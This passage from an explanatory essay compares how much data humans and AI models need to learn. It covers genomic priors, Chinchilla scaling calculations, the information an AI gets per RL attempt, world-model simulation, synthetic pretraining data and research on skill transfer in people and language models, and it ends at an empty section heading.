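Evolution might account for the rest. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than clever learning. Animals start life with highly structured brain connections that let them learn very rapidly. Zador and his coauthors give examples in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024): a spider can build a web soon after birth, and a monkey fears snakes.

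Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold anything like a trained network. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, while leading models take up terabytes. The genome would actually fit in about 750 megabytes, because it has about 3 billion letters and each of the four possible letters can be stored in 2 bits. Storing a single bit about each of the brain's roughly 150 trillion synapses would take nearly 19 terabytes, about 25,000 times as much.

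This rules out a genome that lists the strength of every connection, but not one that holds a short recipe for a large, regular structure, just as a knitting pattern can be much shorter than a description of every stitch. Zador agrees that the wiring is too complex for the genome to specify explicitly, and argues that it must be compressed through a "genomic bottleneck". Shuvaev and colleagues use artificial networks to study how a small genome could encode wiring this way. The size of the genome is therefore a strong argument against inherited knowledge of French vocabulary, for example, but a weak one against inherited expectations about objects or faces.

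The genome also has plenty of room for instructions on how to learn. Adam Marblestone, a former Google DeepMind neuroscience researcher, told Patel in December 2025 that he suspects AI researchers have neglected the goals that the brain trains itself on (*Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*). An LLM has only one goal in pretraining, whereas evolution may have given different parts of the brain many different goals and switched them on at different ages, so that they work like a curriculum. Patel observed that a reward function can be a single line of code, so even a thousand would take up little space.

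Marblestone used a theory by Byrnes to explain how such simple rewards could guide complicated learning. Older parts of the brain have their own crude senses and reflexes. If something small and dark scuttles towards you, they make you flinch. Another part learns to predict the flinch from whatever else is going on, including concepts you have learned. Eventually, hearing that there is a spider on your back is enough to make you flinch, even though the reflex didn't evolve to respond to the word "spider". A child might learn to care about a teacher's approval in a similar way, and then learn a lot from the teacher.

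He also cited surveys of cell types, especially in the mouse brain, that found many more odd and specialised types in the regions that would produce rewards than in the cortex, which does much of the learning. Innate wiring probably requires such variety, because cells need different chemical markers to connect to the right cells. This suggests that the genome specifies these older regions in more detail. It doesn't show that their rewards explain why people learn efficiently, and Marblestone says he doesn't know the answer.

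RL research offers some support for the idea. The LessWrong essay points out that programs with a built-in reward for novelty beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in a well-known Atari set, including Montezuma's Revenge, on which Dubey and colleagues modelled their game. But the essay says rewards probably don't explain most of the gap, and reports that Byrnes agrees. He suspects that the brain has a better way of building and using a model of the world, one that AI researchers haven't discovered yet.

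Sutskever told Patel that evolution may well explain why he could recognise cars well enough to drive at the age of five, when he had spent most of his life at home. But he also points out that people learn mathematics and programming, for which evolution can't have prepared them. This is evidence against inherited knowledge as the explanation for how efficiently people learn, but not against inherited curiosity or a wish to impress others, which could help with any subject. Marblestone and Sutskever could both be right if evolution found the better way of learning that Sutskever credits people with. In that case, evolution explains where people's efficiency came from but doesn't make the comparison with machines unfair, because a machine without that way of learning is a less efficient learner.

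### The next skill

Even if pretraining corresponds to evolution and childhood together, a model that has finished it should be able to learn its next skill with about as little teaching and practice as an educated adult, and Patel says it can't. AI companies hire at least hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes when they want to add a skill to a model, while a programmer doesn't need a hundred professors to teach her another programming language. Some of the job advertisements are for people who can turn old documents into polished Word files. During RL, the model makes hundreds to thousands of attempts at each task, whereas a student might do a textbook problem once or twice.

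This is the hardest part of the gap to attribute to priors, since a pretrained model already has far more general knowledge than any student. The LessWrong essay answers that trained models often do learn quickly. They can use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its documentation once, and they adopt a company's coding conventions within a session. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* adds that models have learned an unknown language from a book, and considers networks about as good as people at learning from little data when the comparison is like for like.

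Both sides may be right about the same models. The experts' examples are meant for work such as preparing legal filings that a client will pay for, which takes more skill than following a tool's documentation. Patel's evidence also concerns how much data companies buy, which may be more than a model needs. A company that can spread the cost over billions of sessions has good reason to buy ten times as many examples for a small gain in reliability. But if a few dozen examples were enough for professional work, it would be hard to explain why the firms that supply this data earn billions of dollars a year.

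To settle the matter, someone would have to teach the same new skill to a pretrained model and to educated adults, hold both to the same standard, and count the examples each needed. If the model needed, say, fifty times as many as the adults, the gap would be much smaller than a factor of a million, but the model's lack of childhood learning could no longer explain it.

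## Why current training methods need so much data

Prior knowledge is only one proposed explanation for the gap. Some researchers blame the small size of current networks, since larger networks need less data to reach the same accuracy. Others blame the training methods, especially RL, which gets very little information from each attempt.

### What a larger network could save

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, measured how a language model's accuracy depends on its size and its data. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion weights, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted a formula to the results. Researchers call it the Chinchilla law, after a model that the team then built to test its findings:

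L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, the average penalty per token. N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can know exactly how a sentence will continue. The second term is the loss added by having a finite network, and the third is the loss added by having finite data. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

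The formula adds the two costs together, so a larger network can only remove one of them. To see how much data this saves, suppose a developer has a fixed amount of computing. Training takes about 6ND operations, so a 1% larger network has to make do with 1% less data. The larger network lowers the size term by about a% of its value, and the lost data raises the data term by about b% of its value. At the best split these changes cancel out:

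a · A/N^a = b · B/D^b

The size term is therefore b/a times the data term, and together they come to (1 + b/a) · B/D^b. In an infinitely large network the size term vanishes, so the data term can grow to this whole amount without making the loss any worse. The smaller amount of data, D′, then satisfies:

B/D′^b = (1 + b/a) · B/D^b

D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b)

With a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, the result is about 8.5. *The data black hole at the center of AI* rounds this to ten and compares it with a gap between people and models of thousands to millions. If a model has read 100,000 times as many words as a person, an infinitely large network would still need about 12,000 times as many. The essay puts the leading models at roughly 5 trillion weights. If each of the brain's 150 trillion synapses counts as one weight, the brain is 30 times as large as these models. By the formula, making a model 30 times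 as large would cut the data it needs by a factor of only five.

Other estimates of the exponents give similar limits. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published graph and found that the first team's fitting software had stopped too early. Their corrected exponents, 0.348 and 0.366, give a limit of 7.1. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), the two exponents tend to be roughly equal, which simplifies the limit to 2^(1/b). *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) assumes they are equal and puts both at 0.353, which again gives 7.1.

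Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the corrected constants, an infinitely large network would have reached the same loss on about 190 billion tokens, which is still nearly a thousand times a person's 200 million words.

The limit of 8.5 applies only to networks trained on the ideal amount of data for their size. Companies often train a small network on far more text than that because it is cheaper to run than a large one. Its remaining errors come mostly from its small size. If a network has been trained on ten times the ideal amount of data, an infinitely large network could match it with about 29 times less. If driving follows a similar law, the small size of a car's network may account for more of its data needs than the figure of 8.5 suggests.

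### Brains as very large networks

All of this relies on a formula fitted to one kind of network, the transformer, which in these experiments mostly saw each piece of text once. The formula also extrapolates badly. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), its predictions got worse as training runs went further beyond the computing budgets used to fit it. Besiroglu and colleagues found that it did worst on five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per weight, which they left out of their main fit. Chinchilla had 20 tokens per weight. A person who has heard or read 200 million words has received one word per 750,000 synapses, so the formula can't reliably predict how a network with that little data for its size would perform.

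Loss measures prediction, which isn't the same as skill. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* points out that even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, seems to predict the next token better than people do, though people are far more capable. People probably never match a language model's loss, however much data they see, but they get more use out of their worse predictions.

The same essay proposes that brains are enormously oversized networks that learn from small, varied datasets, making large changes to their connections at each step. Such a network would do badly for most of its training and remember few details, but finally settle on solutions that generalise well. This would explain why people forget so much of what they read yet still reason robustly. The essay calls the proposal speculative and suggests testing it by training networks with trillions of weights for relatively few steps,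 to see whether they make fewer baffling mistakes in arithmetic and image recognition. It also objects to the Chinchilla argument, because those models were designed to save computing, not data.

The essay mentions that people can do surprisingly well after losing much of their brain early in life, which suggests that the brain has spare capacity. But this can also count against the proposal that the brain learns efficiently because of its size, since a smaller network would then have to learn less efficiently. Byrnes grants that the size explanation is coherent but rejects it because brains learn continually, plan with a model of the world, and have wiring that looks nothing like a transformer's.

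Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, tested the effect of network size directly, on a small scale. They limited the training text to 200 million tokens, which matches the estimate for the number of words a person encounters by adulthood. With standard settings, a network with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million because it overfitted, learning quirks of its training text that made it worse at predicting new text. They fixed this by increasing weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training and so discourages memorising. The largest networks did best with about 30 times the usual weight decay.

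The loss then fell steadily as the network grew. The network with 1.4 billion weights matched a standard one trained on 2.09 times as much text, and the researchers estimate that an infinitely large one would match only 2.29 times as much. Averaging the predictions of an ensemble, a group of separately trained networks, helped more. An ensemble of five 1.4-billion-weight networks matched 3.75 times as much text, and the estimated limit for infinitely many, infinitely large networks is 5.17 times. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 8.5, because the standard network in this experiment also went through its text repeatedly.

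Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) claims that a similar approach cut the data needed tenfold. An ensemble with 18 billion weights, trained on 100 million tokens, matched an ordinary model trained on 1 billion tokens.

None of this comes close to a factor of a thousand. Supporters of the size explanation can reply that a brain has about 100,000 times as many synapses as Kim and colleagues' largest network has weights, and that a network of that size may need a different training recipe. But the fitted curve doesn't suggest a large reduction in data at larger sizes, so they need a reason to expect the trend to change.

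### One grade per attempt

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning (RL), which gives a model much less information per unit of computation than pretraining does. Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimates how much less.

In pretraining, the model learns from every token. Specifying one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits. Once the model has learned how common each token is, it can learn about 11 bits from each new token. Late in training, when it can predict most tokens, that falls to about 3 bits.

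In RL with a pass-or-fail reward, a model gets at most one bit of information from the grade at the end of each attempt. The first version of DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model, used about 12,000 tokens per problem on a mathematics competition, and a later version used 23,000. Ord concludes that such models learn less than 0.0001 bits per token, a rate 30,000 times lower than the 3 bits per token of late pretraining. For software tasks that take a person an hour or more, he guesses that an attempt uses over a million tokens, which raises the ratio to about 3 million.

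The figure of one bit is a best case, because it assumes that the model succeeds half the time. If it succeeds with probability p, a grade carries on average:

−p · log₂(p) − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

At p = 0.5 this is 1 bit. At p = 0.01 it is 0.08 bits, because the model nearly always fails and another failure provides little information. It is also 0.08 bits at p = 0.99, so making a fairly reliable model very reliable is slow too.

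The estimate also assumes pass-or-fail grading. A grader could give partial credit, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a finer score. He also stresses that his numbers are upper limits on what a model could learn, rather than measurements of what it does learn, and that some bits are more useful than others. Knowing whether a proof works, for example, is more useful than knowing the exact wording of a forum comment. A millionfold difference in information therefore doesn't imply a millionfold difference in skill, and RL has produced large gains in mathematics and programming. Ord suspects that these gains sacrifice breadth, with a model getting much better at the tasks it trains on and improving less elsewhere.

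His ratio also concerns computing rather than experience. A student who checks only whether her answer to an exercise is right also gets at most one bit from it. But students usually look for the line where they went wrong and learn from that too. A model may read an error message during an attempt, but in the simple pass-or-fail setup, only the final grade determines which way its weights move. That grade applies to the whole attempt, including the sensible steps in a failed one.

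### Hundreds of attempts, and examples to start from

In GRPO, a popular RL method, the model learns by comparing its attempts at the same task. If every attempt fails, none is better than the others, and the model learns nothing. A model that succeeds in 1% of attempts has only about a 10% chance of at least one success in 10 attempts, but a 95% chance in 300. This helps explain why developers use hundreds or thousands of attempts per task, as *The data black hole at the center of AI* describes.

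If the model succeeds once in a million attempts, even thousands of tries will usually be wasted. Developers therefore first train it on examples by people who can already do the task, which is why there is a market for expert data. Besides the Word specialists, the essay lists lawyers who write realistic securities filings and consultants who write sample market research. It predicts, without giving a source, that the suppliers' annual revenue will grow from billions to tens of billions of dollars.

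Patel takes this as a sign that better data, more than better learning, has driven recent progress. He also points to a report that openly available models are only four months behind the best closed ones. He argues that rivals can use a model's public interface to copy its outputs but not its developer's training tricks. This is weak evidence at most, because those tricks also spread when researchers publish their methods or change employers.

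People can also choose what to practise, unlike current models, but *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* argues that this probably doesn't explain much of why people need less data. Choosing could in theory save a great deal of data, yet children often choose to watch the same video hundreds of times and explore a new game almost at random.

### Practice inside a learned model

A learner can get more from each real attempt if it also practises in simulation. Wang and colleagues (2024) designed EfficientZero V2, the Atari program mentioned earlier, to do this with only about two hours of play per game. Before each move, it picks a handful of possible actions, simulates their results, and concentrates its remaining simulations on the most promising ones. It also re-examines its old games with its latest world model, so it keeps learning from the same two hours of play as it improves.

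Its average score over 26 games was 2.43 and its median 1.29, on a scale where the human benchmark is 1. A few large wins account for much of the average. It scored about 23,000 in Demon Attack, where the human benchmark is 2,000, but only about 2,000 in Seaquest, where the benchmark is 42,000.

Dreamer 4 (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) was the first program to find diamonds in the building game Minecraft, a task that takes thousands of steps, without ever practising in the real game. A large network learned from 2,500 hours of recorded human play, including keyboard and mouse actions, to predict the next image after each action. The program then used this network as a simulation of the game and practised in it with RL. It did much better than earlier programs that had imitated 100 times as much recorded play.

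In another test, the researchers kept all 2,500 hours of video but supplied the keyboard and mouse records for only 100 hours. The network still learned most of what it needed to predict the results of actions. A robot might similarly learn how objects behave from ordinary video and need only a little practice with its own arm. Still, 2,500 hours is more than a year of full-time play, far more than most beginners need to find a diamond.

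Nobody has shown that this works for the range of tasks language models do. A simulator for office work would have to predict how a colleague will react to an email or what a client will object to. In programming, running the real code usually takes fewer resources and is more accurate than predicting its result, so developers have had less reason to build a simulator for it.

### More from the same text

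Developers can also get more out of text they already have. In synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, Yang and colleagues (2025) find pairs of similar documents in the training text, train a model to write one document of each pair from the other, and use it to write new documents for the pretraining mix. A model that turns a news report about a flood into an essay about river defences, for example, has to learn what the two have in common. Ordinary pretraining treats the documents as unrelated, so the model doesn't learn this connection.

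The researchers trained models with 3 and 6 billion weights on up to a trillion tokens. Training on the new documents helped more than repeating the old ones, and gave up to about 60% of the improvement in question answering from having 20 times as much original text. But the researchers matched only the number of training tokens. They didn't count the computing needed to find the pairs, train the model that wrote the new documents, and generate them.

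In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) tried to prepare a network for language by training it on data that contains no language. The data came from cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change step by step, each according to its neighbours. They used small random neural networks as the rules and discarded simulations that were too regular to learn anything from. To predict a grid's next state, a model must infer the hidden rule from earlier states, which could be good practice for learning from context.

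Training on 164 million tokens of automata-generated data before ordinary pretraining reportedly improved language modelling by up to 6% and made learning up to 1.6 times as fast. It worked better than preparing the model with 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text. If this held up in general, it would save data and computing.

*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, October 2026) showed that the benefit of automata training depends heavily on the setup. It reproduced a gain of 5.4% with the original settings. Drawing the random starting values of the network's token representations from a much narrower range improved the models with and without automata training, but the ones without improved more, and the gap closed.

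When the total amount of computing was the same, a model did better by going through its text repeatedly than by spending part of its computing on automata, even with only 100 million tokens of text. A larger model trained on 50 billion tokens gained nothing from the automata either. The models lost what they had learned from the automata once they moved on to text. Mixing automata into all of training prevented this but didn't significantly improve the models' language.

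One result supports the original idea. When Stern and colleagues added automata training without reducing the computing used for text, it helped models trained on 50 or 100 million tokens, roughly what a child hears, but the advantage had disappeared by a billion tokens. Built-in expectations about structure may therefore help most when language is scarce. This fits the idea that evolution gives children a head start, though a gain this small wouldn't explain much of the gap.

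### What computing can buy

Most of these methods use more computing to reduce the data they need. EfficientZero V2 runs simulations before every move, Dreamer 4 trains a large simulator, and bootstrapped pretraining needs a second model. The five networks in Kim and colleagues' ensemble each go through the text about 16 times to match the result of training on 3.75 times as much text. The cellular automata looked like the clearest exception until Stern and colleagues compared them using equal amounts of computing.

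Some data savings require almost no extra computation. Kim and colleagues also trained an existing model with 3 billion weights further, on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. With the original settings, it averaged 30.6% on three mathematics tests. Adjusting the weights after smaller batches of examples raised this to 34.5% with the same text. Repeated passes and an ensemble of eight models raised it to 40.6%, compared with 39.2% from training on 73 billion tokens with the original settings. The researchers call this a 17.5-fold saving, but part of it comes from correcting poor settings that the 73-billion-token run still used.

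It is unclear how far extra computing can replace data. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, found that repeating and paraphrasing the same text brought diminishing gains in models with up to 600 million weights. Kim and colleagues expect their savings to persist with more text, but they tested only up to 1.6 billion tokens. Closing a 100,000-fold gap would take five independent tenfold savings, but the savings from repetition, paraphrasing and ensembles probably don't multiply, since all three draw on what a single pass through the text leaves unused.

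A company running out of text can usefully substitute computing for it, but computing is less convincing as an explanation of how people learn so quickly. Byrnes points out that a person replaying a memory isn't paying attention to anything new, so replay replaces experience instead of adding to it.

The exponent b may matter more than any one-off reduction in the data needed. Halving the error that comes from limited data takes 12 times as much data when b = 0.28, but would take only four times as much if b were 0.5. Hoffmann and colleagues urged researchers to find methods that raise the exponents. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the exponent was 0.23 to 0.24 for the standard networks, the larger networks with more weight decay, and the ensembles. Their improvements reduced the text needed by a roughly constant factor, but each further gain in accuracy still took as large a multiple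 of the data as before.

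## How far skills transfer between domains, in people and in machines

A learner can also learn from less data by reusing what it learned in another domain. For more than a century, psychologists have tested how well humans do this, and they have mostly found less transfer than teachers hoped for. But people who make learning the test of general intelligence tend to assume that humans do this well and machines do it badly.

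### Practice that stays where it is

Around 1900, many educators believed that Latin and other hard subjects trained the mind in general. Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, had people practise one narrow task and tested them on similar tasks before and after. Some practised marking every word that contained both e and s. Others practised judging the areas of rectangles, then judged the areas of triangles and circles. Improvement in one task rarely brought equal improvement in another, however similar. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice at one task helps with another only where the two have identical elements, and that it can even do harm. They had only six subjects, but later and much larger studies had similar results.

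Chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than other people on tests of cognitive ability. Chess may have made them cleverer, or clever people may be more likely to take up chess and stay with it. To find out which, researchers teach chess to some children and compare them with others. In *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, Sala and Gobet (2017) combined many such experiments and found that children who learned chess did 0.34 standard deviations better on tests of reasoning and school subjects, enough to move an average child to about the 63rd percentile. According to *Your move*, this figure comes from 24 studies, with 2,788 young people who learned chess and 2,433 who didn't.

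The result looks much weaker once we consider what the other children were doing. If they carried on as usual, the chess group may have done better because a new activity was exciting or because everyone expected it to help. Stricter experiments give the comparison group a new activity too. Music lessons had an effect of 0.25 standard deviations against children who did nothing special, but only 0.03 against children who did another activity. For training in working memory, which holds information in mind for a short time, the effect fell from 0.18 to 0.05. Only one chess study had such a comparison group, and it found an effect of 0.10. Near transfer is real, since memory training improved performance on other memory tasks by 0.44 even in the stricter experiments.

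*Cognitive Training* (Gobet and Sala, 2022) later pooled 14 meta-analyses with 21,968 participants, which also covered video games and exercise games. The average far-transfer effect was 0.12. It fell to 0.00 when Gobet and Sala used only the stricter comparisons and corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, and they consider the question settled.

*Cognitive enrichment through art* disputes Sala and Gobet's conclusion about music, objecting that only a third of the music studies they analysed were randomised trials of learning an instrument. It cites a rival analysis that found a gain of 0.26 for children who learned an instrument, including in literacy and short-term memory, but no gain in mathematics or general intelligence. In *Impact of Education and Music Training on the Development of Abstract Thinking*, a school violin programme had no significant effect on children's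 grasp of abstract patterns in sounds, pictures or geometry.

The newest evidence on memory training is similar. *The asymmetry of working memory training transfer* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) separated training in remembering a list from training in keeping track of a changing list. The first had practically no effect on abilities other than memory (0.008), and the second had an effect of 0.12. It didn't require the comparison groups to have an activity of their own, so participants' expectations could account for some or all of the 0.12.

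### What these experiments don't test

All these studies test whether a few weeks or months of training raise a person's general ability. Even if they are right about chess, they may provide little evidence about how well people use what they already know to learn something new. For example, someone who starts a new job at 40 needs to draw on her experience with customers, spreadsheets and difficult colleagues to learn the job faster.

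Bransford and Schwartz, in *Rethinking Transfer* (1999), argue that the usual experiments miss transfer because participants can't learn during the test. They have to solve a new problem immediately, without books, colleagues or a second attempt. But employers expect new employees to learn quickly, not to know everything on the first day. Bransford and Schwartz therefore propose measuring how well earlier learning prepares people to learn something new.

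In one study, ten-year-olds and college students had to write a plan to save bald eagles from extinction. Both groups wrote poor plans. Nobody realised, for example, that baby eagles might become attached to the people who fed them. By the usual standard, the college students' extra education hadn't transferred. The researchers then asked both groups what they would want to find out. The children asked how big eagles are and what they eat, while the students asked about ecosystems, predators and whether the threats had changed over time. The students' questions were a better starting point for research, but the study didn't measure whether they would have learned faster.

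Another of their experiments did measure later learning. Some students looked for patterns in simplified data from memory experiments, while others summarised a textbook chapter that explained the same experiments. Both groups then heard a lecture. The students who had worked with the data were much better at predicting the results of a new experiment. A third group worked with the data twice but heard no lecture, and did very poorly. The exercise had prepared students to learn from the lecture, although a test straight after it would have made it seem useless.

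Both the exercise and the lecture were about memory, so this was fairly near transfer. So was learning a second text editor after a first, where the benefit was larger on the second day than on the first. These results don't support the claim that chess improves mathematics, but they do suggest that transfer should be measured by how much practice it saves. The woman who knew Spanish learned Italian in 200 hours instead of 300, but her Spanish would have looked much less useful if she had been tested on Italian before her first lesson.

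### Why learning one task changes another

Transfer can happen in a neural network because different tasks use the same weights. If two tasks share structure, the network can learn an internal representation that serves both. That is why an image classifier's edge detectors are also useful for X-rays.

The training rule shows when this helps. To learn task A, the program moves each weight a small step against the slope of A's penalty. As long as the step is small, the effect on task B is approximately:

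change in B's penalty ≈ −step size × Σ over weights of (A's slope × B's slope)

Suppose a network has two weights and a step size of 0.1. If task A's slopes are 2 and 1 and task B's are 1 and 1, multiplying the two tasks' slopes for each weight and adding the results gives 3, so one step of practice on A lowers B's penalty by 0.3. If B's slopes are −1 and 1, the sum is −1, and the same step raises B's penalty by 0.1. This is negative transfer, and it happens here because the tasks need the first weight to move in opposite directions, which outweighs their agreement on the second. If B's slopes are −1 and 2, the sum is 0 and practising A makes no difference to B.

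People suffer from negative transfer too. Bransford and Schwartz describe students who learned to draw up a business plan for a project with fixed costs. Those who did not understand why the method worked also used it where costs were not fixed.

Jonathan Baxter, who began working on this problem in the 1990s, calculated how much a learner could gain from tasks with a common structure. In *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, the learner has to find a set of features that is useful for all its tasks, then combine these features differently for each task. Up to a constant factor, the number of examples it needs per task is at most:

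m = k + W/n

Here k is the number of features, W is the number of weights needed to compute them, and n is the number of tasks. With 10 features and 10,000 weights, a learner with a single task needs about 10,010 examples. With 100 tasks it needs about 110 for each, and with 10,000 tasks about 11. The total still rises, to 11,000 and then 110,000, because every task needs some examples of its own. But the learner has to find the features only once, so after enough tasks it can learn a new one from roughly as many examples as there are features.

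The result assumes that all the tasks, including the new one, come from one common source, which Baxter calls an environment. Tasks such as recognising particular faces fit this assumption because every face poses a similar problem. His *Learning Model Bias* limits the saving to "appropriate environments". He also warns that treating too many tasks as related can do harm, and that there is often no clear-cut way to tell whether a task belongs with the others. Nobody knows whether geometry, contract law and calming an angry customer share an environment. The formula therefore explains how broad training could produce an efficient learner, but researchers have to measure whether it does.

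### Language models that practise mathematics

Mathematics is convenient for measuring transfer because a program can check the answers. Researchers train a language model on mathematics with RL, then test its other abilities. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compared over 20 openly available models that were strong at mathematics, and found that some had also improved in other domains while others had got worse. But developers had trained these models in many different ways, so the comparison alone couldn't show why the results differed.

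Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, ran a more controlled experiment. They used RL to train two models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. They also trained another copy of Qwen on these problems plus 5,000 programming problems. In each run, the model made about 1.6 million attempts. The table gives some of the scores as percentages.

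| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after maths | Qwen after maths and code | Gemma before | Gemma after maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 14.0 | 25.2 | 31.4 | 17.4 | 21.8 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 36.7 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| Difficult science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 49.7 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 72.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
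| Using software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 20.6 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| Conversation about a text (CoQA) | 11.8 | 53.6 | 61.1 | 52.3 | 78.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 56.7 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

After mathematics training, Qwen improved on eight of the 14 tests outside mathematics, and Gemma on only four. Training on the same problems made Qwen better at planning and worse at using tools, while Gemma got worse at planning and better at using tools. The extra programming problems seem to have helped Qwen with mathematics too, although both Qwen runs had the same number of training steps. So transfer can be substantial, but we can't predict where it will appear from the subject of the training.

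The training method also matters. *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026) trained copies of a smaller Qwen model on mathematics with several kinds of RL. On the science questions, the model trained with the best method scored 30.9%, compared with 28.3% for the standard method. The gap was similar on a broad knowledge test. Both comparisons are between trained models, so they show how much the method matters but not how much the mathematics training helped.

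Cheng and colleagues propose an explanation for the mixed results. In their simplified account, a model first chooses a strategy for a problem and then carries it out. RL makes the strategies that work on the training problems more common, and the change spreads to similar problems. For a single training problem, the rule is:

new share of a strategy ∝ old share × (factor by which its share changed on the training problem)^c

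The exponent c measures how similar the two problems are to the model. Suppose a model uses algebra half the time and trial and error the other half. Practice on a problem that suits algebra raises algebra's share there to 90%, a factor of 1.8, and cuts trial and error to 10%, a factor of 0.2. On another problem with c = 0.5, the shares then become 75% and 25%. If algebra is the right strategy there, the model's chance of choosing it has risen from 50% to 75%, which is positive transfer. If only trial and error works, its chance of choosing the right strategy has fallen from 50% to 25%, which is negative transfer.

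The models' answers partly support this account. The researchers had an LLM sort Qwen's solutions to 240 questions by strategy, with 16 solutions per question from before training and 16 from after. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the later solutions used a strategy that didn't appear in the earlier 16 for that question. Some of these strategies may be new. But a strategy that a model uses 1% of the time has an 85% chance of not appearing in 16 attempts, so training may also have made rare strategies more common.

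### Transfer or reminder

Before the experiments began, these models had already trained on far more than mathematics, presumably including program code, science textbooks and plans of all kinds. When practice in mathematics improves a model's programming, the model may be reusing something it learned from the mathematics, or making better use of what it had already learned about programming.

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) supports the second explanation. It trained models with RL in six domains. Mathematics, programming and science improved readily with training in other domains, while logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables mostly needed training of their own. The paper attributes this to pretraining, which had already given the model deep knowledge of the first three that RL in any domain could draw out. It cites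 work in which even spurious rewards, unrelated to whether an answer is right, improved a model's mathematics.

Some gains could be even more superficial. Qwen3-14B-Base had only been pretrained, so its improvement from 11.8% to 53.6% in conversation about a text may largely come from learning to give an answer and stop. The gain in planning is harder to explain this way, but Qwen's pretraining data probably included text about planning problems too.

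Cheng and colleagues tested their models the way Thorndike and Woodworth tested people, straight after practice in something else. That could make transfer look too large, because the pretraining data overlaps with the test domain, or too small, because the models had no chance to learn during the test. To rule out overlap, researchers would need a domain that the pretraining data doesn't cover, such as an invented programming language. They could then compare how many examples a model needs to learn it with and without the mathematics training. The cellular-automata experiments used data that didn't overlap with language, and the benefit disappeared once the models had enough text.

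The motor commands that make one robot arm lift a cup are useless to an arm with different joints, but a dropped cup falls the same way for both. Knowledge of how objects behave should therefore transfer between bodies, or from videos of people, better than knowledge of how to move. Dreamer 4's success with Minecraft videos is encouraging, but it always controlled the same figure in the same game, so it never had to adapt to a new body. Sutskever told Patel that robots can become dexterous after a huge amount of simulated training. He gave no figures, but said that training a robot in the real world to pick up a new skill as quickly as a person "seems very out of reach". As with cars in a new city, the useful measure would be how many hours of practice a robot's earlier experience saves.

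### The student who practised for 10,000 hours

Sutskever uses two students to illustrate the weakness he sees in current models. One wants to be the best at competitive programming and practises for 10,000 hours, until she has solved every problem and memorised every technique. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel both think the second student will have the better career. Sutskever says that models are like the first student, but more extreme, because developers collect every past contest problem and then generate more to train them.

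Patel asked what the second student had been doing before her 100 hours. Sutskever said she had "it", and that he had known a student like this at university. So by his account, she will do better because she was already a better learner. The same problem arises with chess masters, who score well on reasoning tests although chess probably didn't make them cleverer. The story shows that a contest result after 10,000 hours is poor evidence of wider ability, but not that the practice harmed the first student.

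For that, we need to compare the same student before and after practice, as Cheng and colleagues did with their models. The practice helped in some areas and hurt in others. Some of the losses fit Sutskever's suspicion that RL makes models "a little too single-minded". Qwen followed instructions less well and used fewer strategies per question. On many of the mathematics tests, the trained models were more likely than the originals to solve a problem at the first attempt, but solved fewer of the problems when allowed 1,024 attempts. But practice doesn't always seem to narrow what a model can do. On a difficult puzzle called BoxNet, mathematics training raised Qwen's success from 3.8% to 9.9% at the first attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024 attempts.

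The kind of practice may also matter more than the amount. Cheng and colleagues trained another copy of Qwen to imitate about 40,000 worked solutions from a larger model, going through them one and a half times. It scored 63.0% on the 2024 AIME competition, compared with 33.1% for the copy trained with RL and 14.3% before either kind of training. But its programming score fell from 29.4% to 18.8%, and its instruction-following score fell from 66.2% to 22.0%. The RL copy lost much less, although it had made 1.6 million attempts and the imitation-trained copy had seen only 60,000 solutions. Some of the imitation-trained copy's scores on other tests were exactly zero, which looks more like a failure to answer in the required form than a loss of all knowledge. Even so, it was better than the RL copy at competition maths and clearly worse across other tasks, as Sutskever would expect, although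 it had practised less.

None of these models corresponds to the second student. To test the whole comparison, researchers would have to train two models to the same contest score, one with a hundredth of the other's practice, and see which learned the next subject faster.

### What gradient descent favours

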